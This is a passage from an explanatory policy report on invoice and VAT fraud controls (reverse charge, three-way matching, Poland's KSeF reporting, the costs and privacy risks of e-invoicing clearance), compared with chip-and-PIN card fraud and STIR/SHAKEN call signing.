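*Effects of the Reverse Charge Mechanism on VAT Gaps* (Bohne, Hines and colleagues, 2025) used differences in when the 27 EU countries introduced the reverse charge, and for which goods, to estimate its effect on their overall VAT gaps from 2000 to 2020. It found no significant effect, although most of the main estimates pointed to a small fall.

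VAT gaps fell after countries applied the reverse charge to industrial crops and to construction, but the construction result was not significant under an alternative method. The researchers found no effect for mobile phones, other electronics or waste.

The reverse charge may still stop missing traders, despite the overall result. Bohne and colleagues cite a study by Bussy and Tassi of 54 introductions of the measure, which estimated that it reduced fraud by 0.7–0.9% of the VAT gap. The gap averaged about 15% of expected revenue, so this would lower it by only about 0.1 percentage points. A change that small would be almost impossible to see in figures that the European Commission can later revise by two points, as it did for Italy.

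Fraud can also move elsewhere. Bohne and colleagues cite Stiller and Heinemann's finding that the reverse charge eliminated missing-trader fraud in the country that adopted it but shifted some to countries that hadn't. In Bohne and colleagues' own data, a country's VAT gap rose slightly when a main trading partner adopted the measure, but the increase could be due to chance. The fear that shops would evade more has less support, since Tassi and Bussy found no increase in evasion on sales to consumers in Germany.

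### What can an honest buyer check?

The measures above protect tax revenue. A buyer also needs to avoid paying false invoices, and it knows things the tax office doesn't, such as whether it ordered any steel.

Accountants use three-way matching, which compares an invoice with the order and the delivery record. Suppose the builder orders ten tonnes of steel at 1,000 a tonne, but its warehouse signs for only eight. An invoice for 10,000 fails the check even if it is authentic, because the builder should pay 8,000. An invoice from a stranger fails because there is no order. Infor.pl's *KSeF nie wykryje fałszywej faktury* reports that experts still recommend such checks for invoices in Poland's KSeF, and that they also recommend comparing invoices with past dealings with the supplier.

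Three-way matching doesn't stop payment diversion, because it doesn't show whether the bank account is right. Spider's Web describes a Polish criminal group that changed the account numbers on invoices the recipients were expecting. A buyer can confirm any new account by calling the supplier on a phone number already on file.

Matching also works only if the buyer is honest. A builder that buys a false invoice can write its own order and sign its own delivery note. An auditor therefore needs evidence from someone outside the scheme, such as the haulier who supposedly moved the steel. A bank transfer is weaker evidence, because the ghost firm can return the money in cash and keep a fee.

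### What happens when a buyer reports an invoice?

When KSeF became compulsory, Polish firms had to use a general contact form to report a suspicious invoice. The ministry added a dedicated reporting function to its app on 24 April 2026, according to Pagero's *Scam invoice reporting available in KSeF 2.0 taxpayer application*.

The buyer, or an employee with access to the invoice, reports each invoice separately and gives a reason. Ministerstwo Finansów's *Podręcznik KSeF 2.0 Cz. III Dodatkowe funkcjonalności KSeF* (2026), the finance ministry's handbook, lists several warning signs:

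- The buyer has never dealt with the seller or made the purchase.
- The seller doesn't respond, or is missing from public business registers.
- The invoice demands payment unusually quickly or contains links to suspicious offers.
- The Polish is poor enough to suggest a foreign author or machine translation.

The last sign, language errors, goes back to judging the document itself, and it is becoming less useful now that AI can write fluent Polish. The ministry advises firms to look for several signs, since a language error may be an ordinary mistake. It also tells them not to report invoices for real sales because they dispute the price, received poor service or want to harm a competitor.

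A buyer that reports an honest supplier by mistake can withdraw the report, again giving a reason. The ministry's handbook doesn't explain whether withdrawing it stops the tax-office checks that Szulc warns about. The administration also won't tell the buyer what it found, so a firm that often reports honest suppliers may never learn that its reports were wrong.

Even a low error rate could create a lot of work. At the volume of KSeF's first month, one mistaken report per 100,000 invoices would mean about 400 a month.

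The ministry also plans to let buyers hide an invoice from their search results. This should make it harder to accidentally pay a false invoice or enter it in the accounts. The invoice will stay in KSeF, and the system won't notify the seller that the buyer has hidden it.

Buyers' reports are most useful against fraudsters who invoice firms that never ordered anything. They are much less useful against ghost firms that sell false invoices, because the customer wants the invoice and won't report it.

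### Which measures have causal evidence?

The clearest evidence of an effect on the tax firms declare is for audits that use e-invoicing data. In Rwanda, combining audits with e-invoicing had a far larger effect than either measure alone, although the estimate is imprecise. In the Dominican Republic, rationing invoice numbers improved filing and payment, with a smaller effect on reported tax. Neither study counted false invoices, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from a reduction in invoice fraud.

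There is good evidence that the reverse charge works against missing-trader fraud in the goods it covers, but not that it reduces a country's total VAT losses. The Indian field trial also provides causal evidence about models for detecting ghost firms, and the results are discouraging. The model identified the right firms, but the inspections had no significant effect on enforcement.

Three-way matching is a sensible precaution, but there don't appear to be comparable studies of its effect on invoice fraud. KSeF's reporting function is too new to judge. A government that already has clearance would therefore do better to pay for thorough audits, and for officials who can quickly close ghost firms, than to rely on a more accurate model alone.

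## What does clearance cost, and who pays?

Clearance costs a government very little. Firms bear most of the cost, and small firms pay the most relative to their size. The best figures on firms' costs come from e-reporting in Pakistan, so they are only a rough guide for clearance.

### What does the government pay?

Italy invested €2.5 million in its exchange system in 2015 and a further €1.2 million to extend it to private trade, according to the OECD (2021). Running the system costs the state €20 million a year, or about a cent for each of the more than two billion invoice files it delivered in 2020.

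The Italian finance ministry estimated that e-invoicing brought in an extra €1.7–2.1 billion of VAT in 2019, roughly a hundred times the system's €20 million running cost. Even if that estimate were ten times too high, the extra VAT would far exceed the running cost. The €20 million covers only the system itself, though, and a government also has to pay inspectors to follow up suspicious invoices.

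Waseem knows of no study that systematically estimates what governments spend on digital tax measures, and instead uses the cost of running a whole tax authority. In most OECD countries, that cost is 0.5–1.5% of the revenue collected. Italy's exchange system costs about 1% of the extra VAT the ministry credits to it, which is in the same range.

### What do firms pay?

Firms pay for software and accountants, but tax rules also take up staff time and can cause frustration or anxiety, as ICTD points out.

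*At What Cost?* (Ahmed, Badran and colleagues, 2025) surveyed firms in Pakistan about the cost of filing VAT returns under the country's monthly e-reporting system. Waseem, a co-author, reports that the smallest firms spend more on preparing and filing VAT returns than they pay in VAT, while the largest spend less than 20% of their VAT bill. In a policy brief, Waseem puts the figure at 40–80% for medium-sized firms. About three-quarters of these costs come from e-reporting, and the rest from filing a VAT return at all.

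The percentages are so high for small firms partly because they pay little VAT. In a hypothetical example, a shop that pays $500 of VAT a year and spends $550 on its returns has costs equal to 110% of its VAT. A manufacturer that pays $500,000 and spends $75,000 has costs equal to 15%.

Peru expected e-invoicing to save firms money. Bellon and colleagues report an estimate that each invoice cost small and medium firms $0.56 on paper and $0.20 electronically. Firms have to print, deliver and store paper invoices, and staff make mistakes when they copy the figures into the accounts. E-invoicing also made it easier for firms to raise cash by selling their unpaid invoices to a finance company.

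A saving of $0.36 per invoice is worth much more to a firm that issues many invoices. Suppose new software and training cost $720. A wholesaler that issues 10,000 invoices a year saves $3,600 a year and recovers the cost in about ten weeks. A builder that issues 100 saves $36 a year and takes 20 years to recover it.

Peru's tax authority reduced these start-up costs by offering a free application and a website where small firms could enter invoices one at a time. *Digitalization and Tax Compliance Spillovers* (Bellon, Dabla-Norris and colleagues, 2022) reports that 61% of taxpayers were using the authority's platforms by 2020. A third had their own systems, and the rest paid an outside company. Small firms that use the free website still have to spend time typing in each invoice.

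The figures from Pakistan and Peru can both be right. Peruvian firms replaced a paper invoice with an electronic one, while Pakistani firms had to issue their invoices and also compile a detailed monthly report.

In Italy, complying with tax rules costs the smallest businesses more than they owe in VAT, according to European Commission research that Waseem cites. But that figure covers all their compliance costs, so without a comparable figure from before 2019, it doesn't show how much clearance added or saved.

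### Do the gains outweigh the costs?

When a government collects another dollar in tax, a taxpayer has a dollar less. Waseem takes this into account with a formula from the economists Michael Keen and Joel Slemrod:

change in welfare = (*φ* − 1) × extra revenue − *φ* × extra administrative cost − extra compliance cost

Here *φ* is the value to society of a dollar of public money, compared with a dollar that stays with the taxpayer. If *φ* is 1.5, a dollar of extra tax is worth $1.50 in public spending but costs the taxpayer $1, for a net gain of $0.50. The formula multiplies administrative costs by *φ* because they use up public money.

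Waseem takes the value of 1.5 from a study of spending on school buildings in California. For the extra revenue, he uses a mid-range estimate of 24%, and he assumes that collecting it costs 1% of the amount collected:

gain from extra revenue: 0.5 × 24% = 12%

administrative cost: 1.5 × 1% × 24% = 0.36%

That leaves a gain of 11.64% of the VAT that firms used to pay, before subtracting the firms' own costs. However, estimates of the extra revenue range from 5% to 48%, and most are in the lower part of that range. At 5%, the gain is 2.5% and the administrative cost is 0.075%, which leaves only about 2.4%.

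The next table subtracts the cost of e-reporting, which is three-quarters of the filing costs in the Pakistani survey. It puts filing costs at 15% for the largest firms, as Waseem does, and at 100% for the smallest, although their true costs are higher.

| Firms | Filing cost, share of VAT | Cost of e-reporting | Net effect with 24% more revenue | Net effect with 5% more revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
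| Largest | 15% | 11.25% | +0.4% | −8.8% |
| Medium | 40–80% | 30–60% | −18% to −48% | −28% to −58% |
| Smallest | 100% | 75% | −63% | −73% |

Waseem concludes that the net effect is negative for all but the largest 20% of firms. By this calculation, even the largest firms barely break even, and the net effect for them falls to −3.4% if their filing costs are 20% instead of 15%. With Pakistan's own revenue estimate, an increase of nearly 30%, the net effect for these firms is between about −0.5% and +3.3%.

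Even if most firms lose, the country as a whole could still gain, because the largest 20% of firms typically pay more than 80% of the VAT. Waseem calls the total effect potentially ambiguous. With the Pakistani costs and 24% more revenue, it would probably be negative. Suppose the largest fifth of firms pay 80% of the VAT and gain 0.4%, while the other firms pay 20% and lose an average of 33%:

0.8 × 0.4% − 0.2 × 33% = −6.3% of all VAT

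On these figures, limiting e-reporting to the largest fifth would turn the loss into a gain of about 0.3%.

The result also depends heavily on *φ*, the value of public money. If *φ* were 2, the 24% increase would be worth 24% instead of 12%, and the largest firms' result would rise to about +12%. If *φ* were 1.2, their result would be about −7%. The figure used for *φ* comes from Californian schools and may be a poor guide to what Pakistan's government can do with another dollar.

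The formula also gives a tax evader's loss the same weight as an honest taxpayer's. That may be reasonable for a shopkeeper who hides some sales to stay in business, but many people would give no weight to the money that a missing trader can no longer steal. If all the extra revenue came from missing traders and their losses didn't count, the 24% increase would be worth 36%. Medium-sized firms with filing costs of 40% would then show a net gain of nearly 6%, but the smallest would still show a loss.

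### Do the Pakistani costs apply to clearance?

Clearance could cost firms either more or less than e-reporting. Waseem describes e-reporting as the lighter measure and recommends it over real-time clearance where a tax authority has limited capacity. Under clearance, a firm needs working software and an internet connection whenever it issues an invoice, not just once a month.

On the other hand, a tax authority that already has every invoice can prepare much of a firm's VAT return, as Italy's does for many businesses. This could remove some of the work that makes e-reporting expensive. Pakistani firms also have to report purchases that their suppliers have already reported as sales, whereas in a clearance system both firms can use the same file.

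The Italian figures allow a rough calculation for clearance itself. With the ministry's estimate of the extra VAT and *φ* = 1.5, the benefit before firms' costs is:

0.5 × €1.7–2.1 billion − 1.5 × €20 million = €0.82–1.02 billion a year

This comes to 41–51 cents for each of the two billion invoices. On these assumptions, Italian clearance is worthwhile if it adds less than about 40 cents to the average cost of an invoice. If Italian firms saved money on each invoice, as the Peruvian estimate suggests, clearance would be well within that limit. But a firm that pays an accountant a monthly fee to send ten invoices could easily spend more than 40 cents on each.

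Waseem's conclusion is therefore a good reason to worry about small firms, but not strong evidence that clearance does more harm than good. To settle the question, researchers would need to survey the same firms before and after clearance became compulsory.

Waseem recommends starting with the largest firms and letting small ones report only totals. But if a clearance system exempts a small steel merchant and its paper invoices still support a VAT credit, a builder can forge one in its name. Exempting sales to households carries less risk, because households claim no credit. For sales to businesses, free software like Peru's lets small firms take part without buying their own.

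### Did the cost drive Peruvian firms out of business?

Firm closures rose temporarily after Peru announced its e-invoicing deadlines. According to Bellon and colleagues, firms' survival rate was lowest about a year after the announcement, around the deadline.

The researchers counted a firm as closed when it reported no further sales. Some of these firms may have kept trading without declaring anything. That would be the worst outcome for the state, which would lose the VAT those firms used to pay as well as any extra it had hoped to collect.

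Whether the closures were a cost of the reform or a benefit depends on how many of these firms were honest.

The closure of firms that auditors had already caught in fraudulent transactions probably did little economic damage. These firms had an average of three employees and together produced less than 1% of the value added in the tax data, according to Bellon and colleagues. But other firms closed too, and the tax records don't show why.

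### Why did firms lose trading partners?

E-invoicing also disrupted firms that did not yet have to use it. For their study of spillovers, Bellon and colleagues followed about 150,000 such firms in Peru, mostly small, from 2013 to 2017. They identified each firm's five largest suppliers and five largest business customers in 2014 and examined whether trade continued after one of them had to adopt e-invoicing.

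| Partner that had to adopt e-invoicing | Change in the likelihood that trade continued that year |
|---|---|
| Supplier | −14% |
| Customer | −11% |
| Either, if the firm also adopted e-invoicing voluntarily | About −7% |

Many of these relationships would have ended anyway. The average firm had 4.2 of these large suppliers in 2014 and still bought from only 2.3 of them in 2015. The estimates measure the reform's additional effect by comparing partners that had to switch with those that did not.

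One explanation is that paper and electronic invoices are awkward to combine, so a company that has moved its accounts to e-invoicing may prefer suppliers whose invoices its software can read. This fits the finding that the fall was smaller when both firms used e-invoicing.

Alternatively, some of the suppliers may never have existed. A ghost firm that had to issue e-invoices might stop invoicing, which would appear in the data as a trading relationship ending. Bellon and colleagues could not distinguish between the two explanations.

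Large companies made up three-quarters of the top suppliers, and few of them are likely to have been ghost firms, which suggests many of the lost relationships were real. But ghost suppliers could explain part of the fall, because the partners that had to switch also included firms that auditors had caught in fraudulent transactions, and many of those firms closed.

Customers had more power than suppliers to persuade other firms to switch, because customers needed invoices to claim their VAT credits. A firm was 26% more likely to adopt e-invoicing voluntarily if one of its customers had to use it, and 7% more likely if one of its suppliers did. The customer effect was small in absolute terms, a rise from about 2.4% of firms to 3.1%. Most small firms kept using paper, even at the risk of losing a large customer.

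In the first year after a partner had to switch, the average firm reported 1.5% less in sales and 4% less in purchases. There is no sign that the lost relationships put firms out of business, because firms with such partners were more likely than others to keep reporting sales.

The 2022 working paper found no clear effect on the average firm's VAT payments. The published version, *Technology and tax compliance spillovers* (Bellon, Dabla-Norris and Khalid, 2023), reports that firms claimed less VAT credit and paid more VAT, and interprets this as better compliance. That is right if the purchases firms stopped claiming for were fake, but a builder that lost a real supplier and began buying steel from an unregistered dealer would also claim less credit and pay more VAT.

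### What happens if the system stops working?

When a country uses one system for all its invoices, a single failure can affect almost every business. According to the European Commission, Italy's revenue agency runs the country's invoice exchange system with technical support from Sogei, the government's IT company. At the 2020 volume, a one-day failure would delay about 5.5 million invoice files. In *Your invoice now needs a boarding pass*, Rocha Jordan (2026) argues that real-time clearance makes tax compliance a risk to a firm's daily operations.

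The damage from a system failure depends on what has to wait for clearance. The Italian system may take up to five days to check a file even when it is working, so a short failure would mainly delay the builder's VAT credit and perhaps its payment to the merchant. In Brazil, the tax authority must normally authorise an invoice before goods leave, so a failure could hold up shipments unless there is a fallback.

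Bellon and colleagues explain that Peru allowed paper invoices in exceptional circumstances, such as an internet outage, but firms had to regularise them promptly.

Forgers can exploit any paper fallback. A builder could make up a paper invoice, date it to a known outage and blame the outage for the lack of registration. The tax office can prevent this by refusing the credit until the merchant has registered the invoice. An honest builder then has to wait for the credit but can still receive the steel.

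Local internet failures may be a bigger problem than a national breakdown in some countries. Waseem advises developing countries to introduce digital tax systems only once at least 70% of businesses have reliable internet, which could still leave up to 30% without it. If those firms used the paper fallback every week, the tax office would again be handling large numbers of documents that it could not check immediately.

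### Who can see a record of every sale?

A full register of invoices shows who a firm's customers are, what it charges them and when its business is in trouble. A steel merchant who saw a rival's entries could use them to undercut the rival's price to each customer. When the register includes sales to households, it can also reveal what people buy and which professionals they consult.

Italy limits this risk by keeping patients' medical invoices out of the exchange system. The revenue agency also does not retain data on the nature or quantity of goods for its anti-fraud work, which makes some fraud harder to detect.

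The risk grows when a government links invoices to other records. ICTD warns that combining identity, payment and administrative data can help detect fraud but can also lead to surveillance, exclusion and coercive enforcement, which can discourage people from joining the formal economy. If enough small traders stay unregistered for this reason, a more intrusive system could collect less tax from them.

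The Business Recorder opinion article *Pakistan’s tax transformation and unsettled question of data security* criticises Pakistan for making digital invoicing compulsory, mainly for retail sales, without a binding data-protection law. It also cites a news report that tax officials will gain access to people's internet, phone and social-media data in tax cases, and says nobody has denied the report. Such access would go far beyond invoices, but without a binding law, traders also have little assurance about what else officials might do with their sales records.

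A register that only has to confirm whether a document is genuine could store just the digest of each invoice rather than its contents. The builder's software would compute the digest of its own copy and check whether the register contained it, so the operator would never need to see the price or the customer's name. Each invoice would need to include a long random number, because otherwise someone could guess likely amounts and compute the resulting digests until one matched.

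A tax authority can't work with digests alone, because it needs the amounts to compare one firm's sales with another's purchases. But a lender or employer that only wants to know whether a document is genuine doesn't need a central record of its contents.

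## What happened when other institutions moved verification to the issuer?

After British banks replaced the magnetic stripe on payment cards with a chip, annual losses from counterfeit cards fell from £129.7 million in 2004 to £4.7 million in 2025. Over the same period, losses from stolen card details used online, by phone or by post almost tripled. US phone companies now sign the caller's number on many calls, but the companies responsible for the most unwanted calls also sign theirs.

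### How does a chip make a card hard to copy?

A magnetic stripe gives a shop's terminal the same data at every purchase. Criminals hide a reader in the card slot of a cash machine, copy each card's stripe and write the data onto blank cards. The bank receives identical data from the copy and the original, so it can't tell them apart.

The chip standard is called EMV, after its promoters Europay, MasterCard and Visa. The security researchers Anderson and Murdoch (2014), in *EMV*, describe how it works. When a shop's terminal is online, a purchase goes roughly as follows:

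1. The terminal sends the chip the date, the amount and a random number.
2. The chip combines these with a secret key to compute a code.
3. The terminal forwards the code to the bank that issued the card. The bank has the same key, so it can check that the code fits the purchase.

A thief who records the code generated by a card's chip gains little, because the next purchase needs a different one. The code serves much the same purpose as a digital signature, but only the bank can check it. In Britain the customer usually enters a PIN as well.

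The first British chip cards were less secure when a terminal was offline, because they carried a certificate that the bank signed once and never changed. A forger could copy it onto another chip and program that chip to accept any PIN. Newer chips sign fresh data for each purchase. Fraudsters can reuse a signed invoice just as they could the old certificate.

Shops had to buy new terminals, and banks gave them a reason to do so by changing who paid for fraud. A shop that didn't use the PIN had to cover any disputed payment. Italian tax law puts similar pressure on a builder, who loses the VAT credit without a cleared invoice.

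### What happened to card fraud in Britain?

British banks introduced the chips between 2003 and 2006. The table's figures for 2004 and 2008 come from Electronic Payments International, those for 2010 from *The Future of U.S. Fraud in a Post-EMV Environment* (PYMNTS and King, 2019), and those for later years from UK Finance. The amounts are in millions of pounds, not adjusted for inflation.

| Year | Counterfeit cards | Lost or stolen cards | Remote purchases | All card fraud |
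|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 129.7 | 114.4 | 150.8 | – |
| 2008 | 169.8 | 54.1 | 328.4 | 610 |
| 2010 | 47.6 | 44.2 | 226.9 | 365.4 |
| 2016 | 36.9 | 96.3 | 432.3 | 618.1 |
| 2025 | 4.7 | 109.8 | 423.5 | 594.9 |

Counterfeit fraud rose at first, and Anderson and Murdoch report that it took five years to fall back to its earlier level. Customers used to sign for purchases in shops and needed their PIN only at cash machines. Once they began typing their PIN in shops too, criminals modified shop terminals to record it. Most British chips also held a copy of the data on the card's magnetic stripe, so a modified terminal collected everything a criminal needed to make a counterfeit stripe card and withdraw cash.

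A fake magnetic-stripe card is useful only where machines still read stripes. UK Finance says that criminals typically use counterfeit British cards abroad, in countries that have not finished switching to chips. Britain's losses from counterfeit cards therefore depended partly on how fast other countries installed chip terminals. King suggests that this explains a further fall in those losses in 2016 and 2017, when American shops were adopting the terminals.

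The PIN had a less lasting effect. Losses on lost and stolen cards more than halved by 2008 but have since returned almost to their 2004 level. Thieves can still use a genuine card that belongs to someone else. Some watch the owner enter the PIN before stealing the card, and others make contactless payments, so they don't need the PIN. Contactless fraud came to £46.8 million in 2025, more than half of all card fraud in British shops.

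*UK bank fraud up by 11% in 2012*, a post on the Cambridge University security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, puts the cost of switching to chip and PIN at £1–2 billion. Annual losses from counterfeit, lost and stolen cards fell from £244 million in 2004 to £92 million in 2010. If chip and PIN caused that whole fall of £152 million a year, it would take about 7 to 13 years to recover the cost, and longer if some of the fraud only moved elsewhere.

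### Did the fraud move online?

Some fraud did move online, but probably less than the table suggests. A chip doesn't protect a purchase where the buyer only types in a card number. Anderson and Murdoch write that criminals first reacted to the chips by moving online. Hayashi (2025), in *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States*, notes that in many countries the share of remote spending lost to fraud rose significantly right after the switch to chips. That is better evidence than a rise in the amount lost, which could reflect more online shopping.

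From 2004 to 2008, British losses from remote fraud rose by £178 million, while losses from counterfeit, lost and stolen cards together fell by only £20 million. A simple transfer from one kind of fraud to the other would therefore explain at most about a ninth of the rise. However, some criminals may have gone online instead of copying even more cards, and that shift would not show up as a fall in losses from counterfeit cards.

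Over the next two years, counterfeit losses fell by £122 million and remote losses fell by about £100 million. If criminals always replaced one kind of fraud with another, remote losses should have risen. Banks were investing in other kinds of fraud prevention at the time, so preventing one kind of fraud need not increase another if there are defences against both.

The growth of online shopping explains much of the longer trend. On the main American debit networks, the value of remote purchases rose from $360 billion in 2011 to $1.8 trillion in 2021. Even at an unchanged fraud rate, losses would have grown fivefold.

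British card fraud losses were 7.4p per £100 spent in 2010, soon after counterfeiting collapsed. The rate rose to 8.4p in 2016, then fell by about a third to 5.7p in 2025, while total losses fell by 4%. Chips almost eliminated counterfeiting, but the fall in the rate after 2016 was due more to whatever limited remote fraud.

### What happened when banks began to check online payments?

France had chip cards decades before most countries, and by 2017 counterfeiting made up 1% of fraudulent domestic card payments. Its overall fraud rate still rose from 2010 to 2015, largely because of remote purchases, which chips don't protect.

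French banks and merchants then adopted stronger checks on online buyers. By 2017, 98% of cardholders had access to such a check, and 73% of merchants supported 3-D Secure, which asks buyers to confirm their identity, for example with a one-time password. The overall fraud rate fell to 5.4 cents per €100, its lowest since at least 2010. King attributes the decline largely to these checks.

Britain's experience with one-time passcodes is more mixed. According to UK Finance, criminals persuade victims to reveal the passcode, then use it to make a purchase or add the card to a digital wallet. The number of remote-purchase cases more than doubled between 2016 and 2025, from 1.4 million to 3.2 million. But the average loss per case fell from £300 to £132, which UK Finance attributes partly to the passcodes.

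Criminals can also persuade the victim to make the payment. British losses from payments that victims authorised rose from £420.7 million in 2020 to £576.4 million in 2025, while losses from unauthorised payments fell from £783.8 million to £703.4 million. Combined losses rose 6%.

The kind of deception changed too. Redirected payments, in which the victim meant to pay someone genuine, fell from more than half of authorised losses in 2020 to under a quarter by 2025. The rest of the 2025 losses went to people the victim had chosen to pay, such as the seller of a car that didn't exist or the promoter of a fake investment.

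UK Finance gives a plausible reason for the difference. British banks can compare the name the payer enters with the name on the receiving account. This may expose a criminal posing as the payer's solicitor, but it doesn't help if the account belongs to someone selling a car that doesn't exist. In the terms used for invoices, the payee is authentic but the offer is untrue. The timing is less certain because investment and romance scams can take years to come to light, so some losses recorded in 2025 came from scams that began earlier.

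The pattern is similar in Europe. The European Central Bank and the EU's banking regulator, the EBA (2025), found that strong customer authentication remained effective against the frauds it was designed to stop, but that fraudsters were increasingly manipulating payers. Payment fraud in the European Economic Area rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024, but stayed at about 0.002% of the total value of payments.

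### Where did counterfeiting continue?

Counterfeiting continued where machines still accepted the old magnetic stripe. In Australia, rules that shifted the cost of fraud onto shops without chip terminals took effect in 2013 and 2014, but cash machines had until the end of 2016 to switch. Counterfeit losses rose in between, as criminals kept using copied cards at cash machines. In 2017 those losses fell to their lowest level since the migration began.

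Australia's total card fraud still rose from A$204 million in 2010 to A$561 million in 2017. The fraud rate nearly doubled, from 3.8 to 7.5 cents per A$100, and remote purchases made up 85% of the losses.

The United States is a more serious counter-example. Card networks shifted the cost of fraud onto shops without chip terminals in October 2015. By 2022, nearly 90% of in-person debit spending on ordinary, non-prepaid cards went from a chip to a chip terminal, up from less than 5% in 2015. An earlier briefing by Hayashi for the Kansas City Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, calculates how much counterfeiting cost per $100 of in-person debit spending:

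| Debit network | 2015 | 2017 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa, Mastercard and Discover | 9.0 cents | 6.6 cents | 9.1 cents |
| Networks that traditionally use a PIN | 3.2 cents | 4.4 cents | 1.7 cents |

In Australia and France the figure for 2021, including credit cards, was about 0.1 cents. The American rates are estimates because the data don't show how each issuer's transactions divide between shops and remote sales, but this is unlikely to explain a ninetyfold difference.

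Hayashi suggests that criminals exploit the magnetic stripe that American cards still carry. They copy its data onto a card with a deliberately damaged chip. When the chip fails, the terminal may read the stripe instead and send the bank data that are easy to copy. Paper fallbacks in e-invoicing carry the same risk.

Counterfeiters who can still use copied cards in shops have less reason to go online, which may partly explain why remote fraud did not surge in the United States. On the Visa, Mastercard and Discover networks, it rose by 2.6 cents per $100, from 14.3 to 16.9 cents, in the two years before the switch, and by less than 2 cents in the two years after. Hayashi also points out that American banks and merchants already had fairly advanced tools against remote fraud by 2015.

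The Federal Reserve's report *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)* nevertheless says that chips shifted fraud from shops to remote purchases. Remote purchases made up 54.3% of debit fraud losses at the larger issuers in 2023, compared with 17.5% for counterfeit cards. Both accounts can be partly right, because remote purchases also grew from 33% to 61% of debit spending on the main networks between 2011 and 2021.

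### Who pays when the stronger check fails?

A stronger check can make people less likely to be believed when it fails to protect them. When cards had only a magnetic stripe, everyone knew criminals could copy them, and banks usually gave a customer who disputed a payment the benefit of the doubt. Anderson and Murdoch write that once cards used a chip and PIN, European banks would argue that a customer whose card and PIN had been used must have been negligent or complicit.

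The record could be wrong. In one case, a thief stole a card from a man on holiday in Turkey and used it in a shop. The bank refused to refund the man because the shop had reported that the buyer entered the PIN. He later got a copy of the receipt, which showed that the thief had signed instead. A business named as the buyer on a false e-invoice could face a similar problem if an inspector treats the system's record as proof of a purchase.

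In the United States, losses moved between the parties as well as between types of fraud. The Federal Reserve reports who bore the cost of debit card fraud at the larger issuers:

| | 2011 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks that issued the cards | 59.8% | 28.3% |
| Merchants | 38.3% | 49.9% |
| Cardholders | Less than 1.8% | 21.8% |

The merchants' share grew largely because remote purchases became more common, and merchants bear most of the losses on them. The increase for cardholders is harder to explain, since Hayashi found no change in consumer protection rules between 2011 and 2021 that would account for it. Banks may have become stricter about refunds, or customers slower to report fraud. In either case, a bank's own savings can overstate what society gains from a security measure.

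### How do phone companies sign a call?

A caller could once make almost any number appear on the recipient's screen, including that of a bank or a tax office. This is called spoofing. Since mid-2021, the largest American phone companies have had to use STIR/SHAKEN, a set of standards for signing the number. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecoms, explains the process in the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026):

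1. The caller's phone company attaches a signed message to the call. It contains the company's name, the number and a grade.
2. The grade says how much the company knows. An A means that it knows the customer and the customer's right to use the number. A B means that it knows only the customer, and a C that it can vouch for neither.
3. The recipient's phone company checks the signature with the signer's public key.
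4. It can then use the result to help decide whether to block the call or label it as suspicious.

The phone company, not the caller, signs the call, and the signature covers the number rather than the purpose of the call. A scammer who rents a number legitimately can therefore correctly receive an A, the highest attestation level.

The system works only on networks that use internet technology, so a signature can't travel across older equipment. GSMA's *TNS 2026 Robocall Report* (2026), a summary of data from the call-analysis company TNS, reports that the largest carriers signed 85% of the traffic they exchanged in 2025, compared with 17.5% between smaller carriers. According to the report, this gap lets criminals hide robocalls among the smaller carriers' traffic.

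### Do signatures identify unwanted calls?

An A grade seems almost useless for judging whether a call is wanted. The FCC cites an industry filing on the ten phone companies that TransNexus, a software company, considered the most prolific sources of robocalls. Of the calls that began with these ten, 89.4% carried an A. Among the largest carriers, 93% of signed calls carried one, according to TNS. The two figures come from different companies' data and may not be strictly comparable, but a recipient who trusted every A would accept most calls from those ten companies.

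The 89.4% covers only ten companies, and some of their calls may have been legitimate, so it is not the share of all unwanted calls that have a valid signature. TransNexus's monthly figures also have a limited base. Its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025* used calls received by well over a hundred phone companies that were its own customers.

Some of these A grades may be accurate because the caller has a right to the number, but others may come from phone companies that don't check. A company whose business is vetting callers told the FCC that phone companies have a conflict of interest, since they earn money from the volume of calls they carry. They get paid for the scam calls they sign, whereas an honest merchant that signs an invoice has to pay the VAT on it.

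The certificates don't seem to be the weak point. STI-GA, which governs them, reports that several organisations applied in 2025 for permission to issue certificates and none passed its review (*2025 STIGA Public Report*, 2026). But strict control over who issues certificates doesn't ensure that the phone companies holding them assign honest grades.

The abuse is concentrated in a few companies, as it was among Ecuador's ghost firms. ZipDX, a phone company that analyses suspicious calls, told the FCC that 45 carriers accounted for 90% of the problematic calls it examined. For comparison, the FCC's database of phone companies had 10,872 entries in April 2026. Because every signature identifies the signer, the system can at least help investigators trace a call to the company that let it onto the phone network.

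### Did unwanted calls become less common?

Complaints fell, but the decline began about four years before the large carriers had to sign calls, so signatures can't explain its start. In Compliance's *FCC Releases Annual Robocall Report* lists 333,146 informal complaints to the FCC in 2018, 135,268 in 2023 and 159,804 in 2024. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, reports that the complaints it received about illegal robocalls fell steadily from the 2017 to the 2024 financial year, then rose slightly in 2025.

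The FTC credits its own enforcement, including cases against internet phone companies that let illegal calls through. It has an interest in that explanation, and people may also have stopped bothering to complain. Two industry groups, INCOMPAS and CCA (2025), told the FCC that illegal robocalls remained "persistently high" despite widespread use of the signatures.

Complaints also don't separate spoofed calls from unwanted calls that show a genuine number. Signatures could have reduced spoofing, but the total would have stayed much the same if scammers moved to numbers they were entitled to use. The FCC decided in 2022 to judge the system by how well it authenticates caller ID, so the system could succeed by that measure without reducing the number of unwanted calls.

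In May 2026, the FCC proposed stricter checks on the companies that pass calls to one another. Each would have to find out who owns the company sending it calls, where that company really operates and whether regulators have investigated it. The evidence would include leases, utility statements and copies of identity documents. AI can now forge all of these, so the proposal depends on how well phone companies verify them. The FCC proposes a separate verification step, and some of the evidence could come straight from government records.

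### Do cards and calls follow the same pattern?

In all three cases below, the remaining fraud passes through something the check doesn't cover, but copying has clearly collapsed only in Britain.

| | British cards | US debit cards | US phone calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| What criminals faked | The magnetic stripe | The magnetic stripe | The caller's number |
| What the issuer now vouches for | Each chip purchase | Each chip purchase | The number, with a grade |
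| Who checks | The card's bank | The card's bank | The recipient's phone company |
| Change in forgery | Counterfeit losses down 96%, 2004–2025 | No lasting fall on the main networks by 2021; rate nearly halved on PIN networks | Unclear |
| Main gaps | Remote purchases and tricked customers | Stripes and remote purchases | Careless or dishonest signers and older networks |
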